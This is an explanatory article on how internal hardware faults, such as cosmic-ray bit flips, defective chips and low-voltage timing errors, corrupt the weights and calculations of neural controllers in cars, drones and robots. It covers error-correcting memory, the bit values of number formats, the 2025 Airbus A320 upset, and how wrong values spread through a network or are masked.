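# Safety of neural network controllers in driverless cars, drones and robots when their internal parts fail during operation

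## What can change inside a neural controller, and why the immediate effect matters

A neural controller is a neural network whose outputs steer a machine, such as a car, drone or robot arm, either directly or through a planner and a low-level control program. The network uses a fixed procedure to combine sensor readings with many stored numbers. An internal fault is an unintended change in those numbers while the machine is moving, or a miscalculation by the chip that combines them. Immediate performance is how well the machine does its task right after the fault, before anyone retrains or repairs the network.

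An internal fault can make a car leave its lane even when every sensor and motor works. A broken camera or a bent rotor is a separate problem, because the controller still computes correctly and the fault affects only its input or how its commands are carried out.

### One pass through a network

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, built a controller small enough to trace from input to output. It moved a seven-jointed arm of the PR2, a research robot, through tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. The network took in a camera image and the arm's position and velocity, and it output seven torques, one for the motor at each joint. It had seven layers and about 92,000 parameters.

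Most of those parameters are weights, which set how strongly one number counts in the calculation of the next. A unit, the smallest working part of the network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum z through a simple function. Here the function is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The network calculates new activations for every image, so a wrong activation lasts for only one image. The weights stay the same after training, so a wrong weight remains in use for later images.

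The first three layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The third layer yields 32 maps of 109 by 109 activations. The network reduces each map to a single point, roughly the place in the image where that filter responded most strongly. The 32 points and the arm's readings then go through two layers of 40 units, and a last layer gives the torques. One run from image to torques is called a forward pass, or an inference, and the PR2 made 20 a second.

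After each pass the arm has moved a little and the camera image is different. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the controller's actions change what it senses next. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone to fly among trees by imitating a human pilot. The pilot steered away from trees early, so the recordings held mostly straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less accurate, brought the drone closer to the trees than the pilot ever had, and had no examples of the hard turns it now needed. In theory, over a flight of T steps, the controller's error can be up to T times larger than its accuracy on the recordings would suggest. Ross and colleagues fixed this by letting the controller fly, having the pilot mark the correct command for each situation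 the drone got into, and training again on all the data. An internal fault could bring the problem back, because a damaged controller may take the drone into situations for which the pilot never gave a command.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

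*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If one input is stuck at 0, the fault is dormant as long as the correct output is 0. When both inputs should be 1, the gate still outputs 0, which is an error. The error becomes a failure only if it changes what the whole system delivers.

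A stored weight behaves similarly. A memory bit stuck at 1 has no effect if the weight already has a 1 in that place. If the bit should be 0, the weight is wrong, but the error can still disappear if the activation it multiplies is zero or the max(0, z) step cuts off the altered sum. This disappearance is called masking. Avizienis and colleagues attribute it to redundancy in the system, planned or unplanned, and to the fact that a system may overwrite a wrong value or never need it.

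Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary. A wrong torque is a failure of the network, because it has left the network. For the robot as a whole it is still only an error, and the arm's inertia may absorb it before the gripper misses the bottle. A torque that arrives too late is also a failure. The worst case for the rest of the machine is probably a wrong torque that arrives on time and without warning, the result of what computer engineers call silent data corruption.

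Faults also differ in how long they last. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on chips that silently compute wrong results, counts manufacturing defects, wear and design bugs as permanent faults. A transient fault is brief and leaves the hardware intact, as when a neutron from a cosmic ray deposits charge in a transistor and flips its state. Intermittent faults come and go, and often precede a permanent one. In a neural controller, even a transient fault can have a lasting effect. If the particle strikes a value in the middle of a calculation, the damage may last only one pass, but if it flips a bit in a stored weight, every later pass uses the wrong weight until the computer reloads it. This is called persistent weight corruption.

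### The argument of 2017

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks to Internal Architecture and Weight Perturbations*, argued that high-risk uses such as driverless cars, drones and autonomous robots require understanding how internal changes during execution affect a network's immediate performance. Engineers normally fit the weights once and then keep them fixed, so a test before release also describes the network in service. If the weights or connections change during operation, the test no longer describes the network in use.

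A neural controller can change internally during operation in several ways. In online learning, the network keeps adjusting its weights as new data arrive. This is attractive where surroundings change or labelled examples are scarce, but the updates can push weights in unwanted directions. Unlike other internal faults, these updates are deliberate, and only the harm is unintended. Hardware defects can also alter weights or cut connections. The network's topology, meaning which units exist and how they connect, might also change by design. For example, a modular robot that rearranges its own body could benefit from growing new units.

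Retraining cannot be the first response when part of a car's neural controller fails, because it takes too long. Cheney and colleagues thought a damaged network would probably recover through learning, and left the speed and extent of recovery to future work. But they held that even a brief loss of performance matters in critical uses. A car travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 kilometres an hour), with a controller that makes 30 decisions a second, moves about 1.1 metres between decisions. A weight that stays wrong for one second can spoil thirty decisions in a row. Levine and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their small network needed only tens of minutes of practice on the real robot, but in ten minutes the car would travel 20 kilometres. Srikanth Thirumalai, head of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, made a similar point in Axios' *Waymo says there's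 no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that physical AI has "no click reboot or reload or refresh". He was talking about models that hallucinate, but a corrupted weight puts the car in the same position.

### The three machines behind the argument

Cheney and colleagues cited one system for each field, and none of the three learned while it was working. Ross and colleagues retrained theirs between rounds of flying, and Levine and colleagues designed their method so that partly trained networks would not have to run on the robot. In these systems, hardware faults were already possible, but learning during operation was still a prospect.

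The driving system, described by Huval, Wang and colleagues (2015) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving*, detected vehicles and lane boundaries but did not steer. Its network divided single camera frames of 640 by 480 pixels into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and predicted whether each block contained a vehicle or a lane boundary. For a vehicle, it also produced four numbers for a box around the car and one for its distance. It ran at 44 frames a second on a desktop graphics card but only 2.5 on a mobile chip. A failed part could make the network miss a real car, detect one that wasn't there, or put a car at the wrong distance. Huval and colleagues warned that false detections close to the car could make a driver-assistance system brake needlessly. The false detections they saw came from overpasses and shadows, with no fault in the network. A corrupted filter weight adds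 a further danger because the network uses the same weight at every position in every frame. The same false detection could therefore recur frame after frame, and software that discards one-frame glitches would likely not remove it.

Ross and colleagues' drone controller was a linear model, not a neural network, although the 2017 paper cites it in a sentence about deep networks. A computer on the ground received the drone's video, cut each frame into 105 overlapping windows, and measured texture, edges and motion in each. It multiplied each measurement by a learned weight and added the products to set the drone's sideways velocity. It sent a command by radio about ten times a second, and a separate program on board kept the drone stable.

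This controller is simple enough that we can calculate what a fault would do. In one frame that Ross and colleagues analysed, the command was a hard left of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measurements of the direction of local texture contributed 0.38 of it. If a fault had set the weights on those measurements to zero, the command would have dropped to 0.09, well below the 0.25 above which Ross and colleagues counted the drone as actively avoiding a tree. The drone would have stayed level and hardly turned. Even without a fault, the controller averaged only about 50 metres between failures in a sparsely wooded park and about 40 in dense forest.

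Of the three, only Levine and colleagues' arm had a neural network driving its motors directly. A bad weight in the last layer would put a wrong torque on one joint. A bad value earlier in the network could shift one of the 32 image points and send the gripper to the wrong place. To compute each point, the network gives every position in a map a share equal to e^a divided by the sum of e^a over all positions, where a is the activation there, and then averages the positions in proportion to their shares. Levine and colleagues noted that this suppresses weak, erroneous activations. It would amplify a strong erroneous one. If the other 11,880 activations in a map were all zero, a single false value of 15 would take 99.6 per cent of the total and pull the point almost to its own position.

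Cheney and colleagues asked the right question for cars, drones and robots, but they tested image classifiers rather than any of these controllers. They damaged AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and to a lesser extent a deeper classifier called VGG-16, and found both fairly tolerant of damage outside their early layers. It is doubtful how far this finding applies to moving machines. Their main score counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses, a measure with no equivalent for a controller that outputs a torque. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also argues that a classifier's fault affects one reading, while a fault in a robot's controller goes on acting on a scene that it has itself changed, so damage thresholds from classifiers do not predict when a robot will fail.

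### Where neural controllers are in use now

The question has become most pressing for driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) puts one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, at the centre of the company's system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an analysis from December 2025, interprets this to mean that a model trained end to end controls the commercial cars. It is less clear how much the cars depend on the model alone. Thirumalai told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, and Waymo (2026) describes fast sensor fusion for real-time control alongside slower vision-language reasoning. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But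 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Tesla sells its system to private owners, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* makes the driver responsible for speed and control at all times, which leaves a person to catch a failure. For robot arms, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* shows that researchers now work with networks that turn images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements, but it does not measure how many factories or homes use them. The evidence is thinnest for drones. Ross and colleagues showed more than a decade ago that a learned controller could dodge trees, but their flights do not indicate how many drones fly under neural control today.

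## How components fail while the network is running

A neural controller's weights pass through several parts of a computer before the controller outputs a steering command. Main memory, usually DRAM, holds each bit of a weight as a tiny electric charge. The processor copies weights in batches into on-chip buffers made of SRAM, a faster memory. Arithmetic units multiply and add the numbers, and control logic directs each number to the right place at the right time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a typical case, the driver-assistance software openpilot, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Openpilot's network, Supercombo, keeps millions of weights in DRAM while the car is driving.

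### Particle strikes

Cosmic rays collide with the upper atmosphere and release showers of neutrons, protons and muons. When one of these particles flips a bit, engineers call the flip a single-event upset. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) classes these upsets as soft errors, also called transient faults.

How long the effect lasts depends on where the particle lands. In an arithmetic unit, it corrupts a single result. In an on-chip buffer, the bit stays wrong until the processor overwrites it with the next batch of weights. In DRAM, it causes persistent weight corruption, which Zhao and colleagues study. These errors go unnoticed unless the hardware checks for them. A strike in the control logic can instead crash or freeze the computer, which is easy to notice.

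The risk of radiation upsets grows with altitude. *Cosmic Rays as an Interdisciplinary Earth Observation Tool* (2026) describes how radiation at cruising altitude, 10 to 12 kilometres up, varies with altitude, latitude and solar activity. Cars and small drones operate beneath most of the atmosphere, which stops most of the neutrons. Muons penetrate further, and *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026) concerns the upsets they cause. Occasionally a burst of solar particles raises radiation even near the ground, which would make upsets more likely in every machine in the region at once, including any backup computers.

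### What error-correcting memory repairs

The usual defence for stored weights is error-correcting memory, which keeps a few check bits with each word of data. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a chosen group of bits even, and every bit position belongs to a different combination of groups.

In a small example, a seven-bit word has check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 and the data bits 1011 at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The stored word is 0110011. If a particle flips the bit at position 6, the groups covered by check bits 2 and 4 each contain an odd number of 1s. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the bit to flip back.

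If two bits flip, this calculation gives the wrong position. For example, when positions 5 and 6 are both wrong, the groups of check bits 1 and 2 come out odd, and 1 + 2 = 3 identifies position 3, where the bit is correct. Designers therefore add an eighth bit that makes the number of ones in the whole word even. One flip makes that number odd, but two leave it even, so odd groups with an even total mean two errors. The memory cannot locate them, but it can warn the processor. Engineers call this scheme SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection, and it needs eight check bits for a 64-bit word.

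Three flips can let wrong data through. If positions 3, 5 and 6 flip, all three groups still have even counts and only the overall count is odd, so the circuit treats the eighth bit as the wrong one and outputs three wrong data bits as correct.

Zhao and colleagues injected double bit flips into Supercombo's weights because standard SECDED memory cannot correct them. Such memory can detect two flips in the same word, so in a car that has it, the outcome would depend on whether the software reloaded the weights or carried on. In one comparison test, they picked the two bits at random from the whole network. Those bits would almost always lie in different words, so the memory would correct both.

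Memory with check bits cannot detect faults in arithmetic. If an arithmetic unit gets a sum wrong and the processor stores it, the memory calculates check bits for the wrong number, and every later check passes. The check also passes when faulty control logic fetches an intact word from the wrong address. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of battery-powered robots that run neural networks, assumes that codes deal with memory faults and for this reason concentrates on arithmetic errors.

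Daniels also lists the processor's caches and registers as unprotected, whereas Xie and colleagues say codes can protect on-chip buffers. Both can be right, because a chip designer can build codes into on-chip memory, but fitting error-correcting DRAM next to the chip does not protect the memory inside it.

### Low voltage and missed deadlines

Between two ticks of a processor's clock, signals have to pass through a chain of gates and settle. At the next tick, a register stores whatever has arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so if the voltage drops too low, the register stores an unfinished result, which engineers call a timing error. Robot designers sometimes lower the voltage on purpose to save battery power, and it can also dip when many circuits switch at once.

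Xie and colleagues simulated the multiplying circuits of an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. The circuits normally run at 0.9 volts, but they already produced timing errors at 0.85 volts. Some of the wrong values fell within the range of ordinary activations, so a check on size alone would miss them.

A timing error spoils one operation without damaging the circuit, but errors keep appearing while the voltage stays low. In on-chip SRAM, low voltage narrows the electrical margin between a stored 0 and a stored 1. Bits then flip and stay wrong until the processor writes to them again. Error-correcting codes can help with these flipped bits if the designer has included them.

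### Defects that pass the factory test

Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that no test has caught. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips in a million in Google's data centres proved defective over their lifetime, whereas the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 in a million caused silent data corruption. The rate of silent data corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms and did not clearly improve over four generations. Mitra and colleagues regard these platform figures as a lower bound because their tests cannot find every bad chip.

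The flaw is permanent, but whether it causes errors at any moment depends on the data, voltage, clock frequency and temperature. On processors that Google already knew to be defective, tests found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days of continuous running. Test programs might provoke more errors than ordinary work does, so Mitra and colleagues also added checks to thousands of training jobs on defective machine-learning accelerators, covering 1 per cent of the running time. The median there was 916,000 per billion hours. They describe such rates as much higher than the rates of errors caused by radiation.

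*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to study permanent faults, with bits stuck at 0 or 1, in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor. Some of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or a "not a number" value, which a program could easily spot. Others replaced a result with zero or flipped some of its bits, and only a minority of the bit-flip cases involved a single bit. The errors also recurred at regular intervals that matched the groups of calculations the processor runs in step. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time therefore simulate a defective arithmetic unit poorly, although they may simulate a particle strike in memory fairly well.

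Ageing produces similar faults later in a chip's life. Transistors slow down with use, which gradually reduces the spare time the designer left before each clock tick. The slowest circuits miss the deadline first, perhaps only on a hot day, so the fault may look intermittent before it becomes permanent. The deterioration in Google's data is mostly of a different kind, in which a weak chip passes its factory tests but breaks down early. Manufacturers found such early-life failures in 29 per cent of the chips that Google returned for close analysis. Mitra and colleagues do not attribute these failures to end-of-life ageing, because they usually came long before the chips were due to wear out. Cars may stay in use longer than data-centre servers, so late ageing could matter more in cars than at Google.

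A bad chip may silently corrupt data, but it may also crash or freeze, and those visible failures help operators find it. On one large server platform, a few days of testing before use found only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Tests during service found another 29 per cent, and tracing suspicious events found 49 per cent. Checks built into critical software services found the remaining 10 per cent.

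### From the data centre to the car

If each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars had one processor from the same population as Google's, about four cars would have a chip that silently corrupts data. Each of those four would produce a wrong result every couple of months of running, while nearly all the others would produce none. The average error rate across the fleet would look tiny, but the errors would keep recurring in the same four cars. Masking would eliminate some of the wrong results before they reached the steering.

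The real number could be lower. Xie and colleagues note that autonomous vehicles widely use duplicated computation, in which two circuits do the same calculation and compare results, so a car may catch an error that a server would miss. Car makers may also require stricter factory tests than server buyers do.

The rate in cars could also be higher. A car's computer has to work in both freezing and hot weather, which gives a flaw that depends on temperature more chances to appear. Google can also move work off a suspect machine and take its time testing it, which nobody can do with a car on a motorway. Mitra and colleagues measured no vehicle computers, so their data are a much better guide to how these flaws behave than to how many cars have one.

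### Analog and neuromorphic chips

Some chips store weights and do arithmetic in the same place. In an analog chip, each weight is a physical device whose charge or conductance sets how strongly it passes a signal on. This design saves time and energy, but the weights can drift.

*Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Neurocontrol Architectures* (Troudet and Merrill, 1992), written for NASA, describes a neural controller that set the fuel flow and nozzle angle of a simulated fighter aircraft. The controller was modelled on ETANN, an early analog neural-network chip. The chip's weights could decay with time or fail suddenly when charge leaked away, and a weight or a unit's output could also stick at its highest or lowest value. Slow decay leaves some time to react, since in the simulations one critical connection could lose almost half its strength before the aircraft's response began to oscillate out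 of control.

Drift in an analog weight triggers no error signal, and the weight stays wrong until something rewrites it. SECDED cannot detect or correct the drift because it checks bits, and an analog weight has none. To detect drift, the controller would need a reliable digital copy of its weights and a way to compare the analog weights with it.

Neuromorphic chips, which can be analog or digital, imitate nerve cells more closely, with units that exchange brief pulses called spikes. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a radiation test of a digital design called ODIN, running on a reprogrammable chip that stores its circuit layout in flash memory. The researchers triplicated parts of the design so that a majority vote could override a single fault. They then had it classify images of handwritten digits in a neutron beam, which delivers as many particles in hours as a chip would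 normally encounter over a very long time.

In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy held steady at around 82 per cent, whether or not the network was learning during the run. In two of six longer runs, which took about four hours each, accuracy suddenly collapsed. The researchers suspect that faults outside the weight memory, which their simulations of flipped weights did not include, may have contributed. Because beam time was limited, they tested only the learning version in the long runs. They therefore could not tell whether learning made the collapses worse, for example by writing the effects of a brief fault into the weights.

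Because the test had only six long runs, it is better evidence of how such a chip fails than of how often it fails. It is also weak evidence about the much larger processors in driverless cars, which have different memories and different protection.

### The Airbus A320 upset of October 2025

An aviation incident shows how such a fault might reach the controls, although the computers involved run conventional flight-control software, not a neural network. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the records of US accident investigators. According to the French investigation bureau's preliminary notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB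 operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the upset lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The bureau thinks it likely happened during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers, known as ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that one of them, ELAC 2, had malfunctioned and that technicians replaced it.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), narrowed the problem to one type of computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. In the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same computer running earlier software was not affected.

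European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day, requiring airlines to replace L104 before the next flight, in most cases by going back to the previous version. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, put the number of jets involved at about 6,000. The US directive, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, about 550 of which might need the change. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the European emergency order. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but allows approved versions other than the old one. It still describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

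The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the solar explanation. In it, Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer pointed out that radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. A solar event raised it to almost ten times the normal level on 11 November, after the incident. An ordinary cosmic-ray particle remains a possible cause, because those arrive all the time.

Airliners normally have several channels do the same calculation and use a vote to override any channel that disagrees. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data. Airbus has not confirmed this. But if Airbus is right about which versions are vulnerable, a software update was enough to expose a weakness in unchanged hardware. Something similar could happen to a driverless car when its maker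 installs a new network and new surrounding software, even if the chip had passed a radiation test with the old ones.

A count of confirmed hardware faults would probably miss many real ones. It is not yet publicly established which value in the A320's computer went wrong, or even whether a particle caused the error. A driverless car could leave investigators with less evidence, because restarting its computer would reload the weights and erase a flipped bit. Without a log, the crash might look like an ordinary mistake by an undamaged network. Permanent defects can also be hard to confirm. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of the chips that Google sent back for analysis.

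Daniels helped write Airbus A380 landing gear software that recorded such events. The software kept three copies of every critical value, restored any copy that a particle had corrupted, and stored a count of the repairs in memory that survives a power cut. He suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude, but would still like to know how often they have occurred in practice.

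## How one wrong value spreads through the network

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the number format determines how much each bit affects the weight's value. One flipped bit can change a weight by half a per cent or turn it into a number with 37 digits, depending on the format and the bit's position.

### What each bit is worth

Battery-powered machines often store weights as 8-bit integers, a format called INT8, to save energy. Under the rule in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, the software divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight in that layer to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.5, the step size is about 0.0039. A weight of 0.012 comes to 3.05 steps, so the computer stores 3, which is 00000011 in binary.

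From right to left, the first seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The leftmost is the sign bit, worth -128 in two's complement, the usual scheme. Flipping the rightmost bit only turns 3 into 2, but flipping the sign bit turns 3 into -125, which is a weight of about -0.49. A weight that had little effect now nearly matches the largest in the layer in magnitude. This is the largest change one flip can make to an INT8 weight, because every other bit is worth at most 64 steps and no 8-bit pattern represents infinity.

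A fixed-point number is also stored as a count of steps, but the designer chooses the step size in advance instead of fitting it to the weights. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, compared three 16-bit formats on a simulated drone. With 4 bits before the binary point and 11 after it, the format covers roughly -16 to 16, and flipping the sign bit of 0.012 gives about -15.99. With 10 bits before the point and 5 after it, the same flip gives -1,024. The drone flew equally well with all three formats without faults, but the format with the narrowest range tolerated flips best, because range that the weights never use only allows larger errors.

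Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in base 2. A weight of 0.012, for example, is 1.536 × 2^-7, and the computer stores the sign, the exponent and the fraction separately. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It stores the exponent with 127 added, so -7 becomes 120, or 01111000. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the exponent from -7 to 121. This multiplies the weight by 2^128 and gives about 4 × 10^36. Another 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, and the top one is worth 16, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 65,536 and gives about 786.

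| Format | Lowest bit flipped | Sign bit flipped | Next-highest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.008 | -0.49 | 0.26 |
| Fixed-point, 4 bits before the point | 0.0117 | -15.99 | 8.01 |
| float16 | 0.012 | -0.012 | 786 |
| bfloat16 | 0.012 | -0.012 | 4 × 10^36 |

The sign bit is the most dangerous one in INT8 and fixed-point, but in floating point it only turns 0.012 into -0.012.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced such a jump in a language model running on a graphics processor. They used a 32-bit floating-point number, which also has eight exponent bits. Flipping its top exponent bit changed it from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. The program multiplied the next value by this number and produced a wrong answer without any warning.

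For any weight smaller than 2, the top exponent bit is 0, and as long as it stays 0, the weight stays below 2 whichever other bit flips. In the example, the next four exponent bits are 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to nothing. The bit worth 4 is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 16, to 0.19. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern, from tests on a network used to detect anomalies in satellite data. The gradual damage peaked at bit 25, the exponent bit worth 4, while most of the fatal faults came from the top exponent bit, where a flip can produce infinity or "not a number" (NaN).

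Some experiments exclude the top exponent bit from random flips. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) did this in image-recognition networks to avoid persistent infinities and NaNs. Accuracy still dropped abruptly, mainly because of one or a few flips in the other exponent bits. A real particle strike can flip the top bit too, so tests that exclude it probably make a network look more robust than it is.

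Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three language models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Without faults, the model Phi answered 84.00 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Its score fell to 62.79 per cent when they flipped the top exponent bit in float16, and ranged from 80.46 to 92.89 per cent when they flipped bits in other positions. The highest of these scores must be partly noise, since it is above the fault-free score, but a drop of 21 points is hard to explain as noise.

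They ranked the formats from most to least tolerant as integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 and bfloat16 have equally large exponents, but a random bit flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 in float32 and one time in 16 in bfloat16, which probably explains why float32 ranked higher. Float32 would lose this advantage if a fault struck every bit of memory with equal probability, because its weights take up twice as many bits and so would be hit twice as often.

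A second bit flip in the same weight seems to lower a model's score at least as much as the first. Across 13 tasks, Phi averaged about 65.5 per cent without faults, 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two. The second flip matters because error-correcting memory can repair one flip in a word but can only detect two.

### How far a wrong value reaches

Researchers first worked out how these errors spread in chips built for convolutional networks. According to Chai and colleagues, Li and colleagues analysed in 2017 how number formats, bit positions, layers and the reuse of data affect the spread. Wan and colleagues based the faults they studied partly on that work and found that a wrong weight did more harm than a wrong activation, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times.

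In the third layer of the PR2 robot's network, a wrong weight affects more sums than a wrong activation does, and for longer. A wrong weight in one filter enters all 11,881 sums of that filter's map in every frame. If the filters are 5 positions wide and 5 high, one wrong activation entering the layer reaches at most 25 positions in each of the 32 maps, or 800 sums, and the next frame replaces it.

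Some networks keep activations for longer. A language model produces its answer word by word and saves intermediate results from earlier words in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. An error in one of these results can affect every later word. A wrong word also becomes part of the input for the next. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, less than with flips in the weights. In code-writing tests, the three models averaged 42.43 per cent without faults. A wrong activation while they were reading the task lowered this to 40.18, and a wrong weight lowered it to 38.23. The difference between the two faults is small, but it is consistent with a wrong weight continuing to disturb the rest of the answer.

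### How errors disappear

If the INT8 weight that changed from 0.012 to -0.49 multiplies an activation of 2, the unit's sum falls by about 1. If the sum was already -0.2, it becomes -1.2, and the max(0, z) step, called ReLU, outputs zero in both cases, so the error disappears. If the sum was 0.3, the output falls from 0.3 to zero. This leaves an error of 0.3, which a larger fall in the sum would not increase.

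ReLU gives no such protection against errors that raise the sum. A stored -3 is 11111101 in binary, and flipping its sign bit gives 125. The weight jumps from about -0.012 to 0.49, the sum rises by 1, and ReLU passes on the new sum if it is positive.

Max-pooling is also more likely to pass on a wrong value that is too high than one that is too low. This step shrinks a map by keeping only the largest activation in each small block. If a block holds 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and a fault changes 0.4 to -3, the result is still 0.9. If the fault changes 0.4 to 50, max-pooling keeps the 50 and discards the three correct values. Wan and colleagues nevertheless credit ReLU and max-pooling with making the first two layers of their drone's network more resilient than later ones.

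Saturation limits errors in both directions. Some networks use a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output stays between -1 and 1. If a unit's sum is 5, its output is 0.9999, and a fault that raises the sum to 500 barely changes that output. A fault that changes the sum from 5 to -500 still moves the output from almost 1 to -1, so saturation limits the size of this error but does not prevent it.

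Integer hardware can also saturate, replacing any result beyond its range with the largest value it can store. This is useful because storing values in 8 bits does not limit errors in the arithmetic. The accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds the products in 24 bits. A product of two such numbers is at most 16,384, but an error in the second-highest bit of the running sum changes it by more than four million. Timing errors at low voltage affect the high bits most often, because carries pass through more gates to reach them. If the chip saturates when it converts the sum back to 8 bits, the corrupted value is limited to the largest ordinary output, which can still be wrong enough to matter.

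Leaving a term out of a sum usually does less harm than including an enormous wrong one. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) applies this idea to chips that can detect an error in a chain of multiplications and additions. In its simulations, a chip that detects an error discards the last four terms of the chain, so the sum is slightly incomplete but contains no wildly wrong number.

Whether a stuck bit does any harm depends partly on the value it is stuck at. In a small navigation network, Wan and colleagues counted about seven 0s for every 1 in the stored weights. A memory cell stuck at 0 was therefore much more likely to hold the correct bit than one stuck at 1.

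### How normalisation spreads an outlier

Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer robot controllers, contain a normalisation step that can carry one error to every unit at once. A transformer passes long lists of numbers through a stack of similar blocks. Before the main calculations in each block, the normalisation step brings the numbers into a standard range, commonly by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread.

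In a layer of 1,000 units whose activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a fault that changes one activation to 1,000 raises the mean to about 1 and the standard deviation to about 32. Normalisation then reduces the faulty value to about 32, but it also shrinks the differences among the other 999 activations to about a thirty-second of their original size, nearly erasing the information they carry.

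An outlier of 10^36 turns all 1,000 units to zero. The computer squares the outlier to find the standard deviation, and the square is larger than bfloat16 or float32 can hold, so the computer records infinity. It then divides each unit's value by infinity, which gives zero. The network may still produce a well-formed output that has little to do with its input.

Xie and colleagues saw the milder effect in a language model that planned tasks for an agent in the video game Minecraft. One error raised the mean in a layer from 5.36 to 9.93. In the smaller network that carried out the plans, also a transformer, an error raised the standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to a few activations in large language models that are far bigger than the rest even without a fault and dominate both statistics. This suggests that a small transformer steering a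 drone could be less affected by such errors than a large one, though two networks are too few to establish a rule.

Xie and colleagues found a weakness in the calculations just before normalisation, where an outlier can still distort the mean. This is compatible with Chai and colleagues' finding that normalisation was the least vulnerable part of their models, because Chai's team measured errors that first appear in the output of that step, after it has computed the mean. When a fault changed that output, the model's final output was usually wrong in less than 2 per cent of cases. For the last layer, which chooses the next word, the figure exceeded 18 per cent in one model.

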